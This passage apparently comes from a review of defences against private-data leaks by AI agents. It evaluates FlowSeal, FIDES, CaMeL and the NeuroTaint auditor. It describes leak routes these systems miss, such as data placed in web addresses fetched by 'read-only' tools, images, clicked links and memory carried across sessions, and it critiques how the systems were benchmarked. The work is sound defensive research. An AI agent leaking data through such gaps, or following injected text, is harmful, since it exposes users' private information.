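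FlowSeal would be unusable without this model. When the researchers replaced it with automatic refusal, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient in the tests was unknown and nobody answered requests for permission. When they used automatic approval instead, one of the attacks revealed 24.9% of the private items. The full system completed 72.4% of the harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% that the best prompt-based defence completed.

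Those tasks did not require any private data. In another test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to see private records and the owner was willing to consent. FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often. This is a considerable drawback for an assistant whose job includes sending people the documents they need.

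The researchers also tested the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where FlowSeal reduced leaks from 34.7% to zero. But they counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to Notion, so they would have missed a fact revealed only by what the agent chose not to delete.

FlowSeal also wrongly treats read-only tools as unable to leak data. Its published procedure runs any function on its list of read functions without checking what the call sends out. If a developer put fetch_page on that list, the agent could send private data in a web address. The threat model excludes prompt injection and side channels. FlowSeal also doesn't protect unregistered records, and one test conversation leaked a health detail for this reason.

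Shim and colleagues write that FIDES relies on the language model to enforce its policies, but Costa and colleagues describe it as using ordinary code to check each call. The FlowSeal tests did not include FIDES, so they do not show which system protects better.

### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, the auditing program by Cai and colleagues, examines a log after the agent has finished. It builds a graph of where each piece of text came from and saves the graph between sessions. For each call to a sink, it looks for signs that text from an untrusted source reached the call, starting with the cheapest test:

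1. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the source text.
2. It compares the wording of the source and the call.
3. It compares their meaning, which can reveal a paraphrase.
4. It compares the call with small parts of the source, in case only one paragraph matters.

If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the call without the source. The confidence the model reports is not a measured probability.

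Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, untrusted text is supposed to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these flows, and 92.1% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline that the paper calls FIDES.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
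|---|---|---|---|
| Source affects only the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other flows, mostly copied or reworded text | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Harmless, several sources or same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Other harmless scenarios | 186 | 2 | 97 |

The result for choices is encouraging, but it is about the influence of a stranger's text. In principle, the same method could test for the job-offer leak if an analyst listed the inbox as a source.

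NeuroTaint's false alarms are a bigger problem than their number suggests. It flagged all 14 harmless scenarios designed to test overlapping topics, and people in an office often read about a subject and then write about it. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had been of this type and NeuroTaint had flagged all 100, only about 65% of its warnings would have been correct.

The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves, though they fixed its labels before comparing NeuroTaint with the baseline. The two scored almost the same on two benchmarks by other researchers. Those benchmarks measure whether an action was unsafe, not where its cause came from, so they are a weak test of what NeuroTaint is designed to do.

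### Whether the baseline is really FIDES

Cai and colleagues describe the FIDES baseline as treating a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues published behaves differently. It tracks labels on the context and on stored variables. If it labelled the whole context, it should mark nearly every sink call that follows an untrusted source in the same session, so it would raise many false alarms but miss few flows.

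The baseline missed 92 of the 200 flows. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it did not recognise the tools or was not connected properly. Leaving out those four frameworks raises its F1 score only to about 0.58, still below the 0.67 that a program would score by flagging all 400 scenarios.

The baseline also lost its labels between sessions, which helps explain why it found only five of the 30 flows across sessions or agents. In Costa and colleagues' model, stored data keeps its labels. The comparison therefore provides good evidence that NeuroTaint does better than a simple path rule on this benchmark, but little evidence about how it compares with FIDES.

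A company could use both systems, because FIDES can block a call before any data leaves, while NeuroTaint reports the leak afterwards. A NeuroTaint audit takes 0.25 seconds on average and does not interrupt the agent, so a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but does not stop the employee's task.

NeuroTaint still depends on a correct list of sinks. In the tests, tools that search the web or open pages are listed only as sources. A company that copied this list would miss private data in the URLs that fetch_page requests, just as it would with a mislabelled tool graph.

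### Coverage of the six leaks

FIDES, FlowSeal and NeuroTaint all concentrate on tool calls, so with their default settings none covers leaks through images the client loads or links the employee clicks. A company would need a separate defence for these, such as a client that displays only plain text.

In the table, "untested" means that the design could cover the leak with suitable labels and rules, but the experiments above did not test this. "Unclear" means that the evidence above is not enough to tell whether the design covers the leak.

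| Leak | FIDES | CaMeL | FlowSeal | NeuroTaint (after the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or preview that the client loads | Excluded by default | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Web request by a "read-only" tool | Untested | Untested | Excluded if the tool counts as a read | Untested |
| Choice among fixed actions | Excluded from the guarantee | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered for strangers' text, untested for private data |
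| Memory between sessions | Untested | Unclear | Untested for private data, excluded for injected instructions | Covered |
| Link that the user clicks | Excluded by default | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other agents | Untested | Covered only with split messages | Partly covered | Covered if the full log is available |
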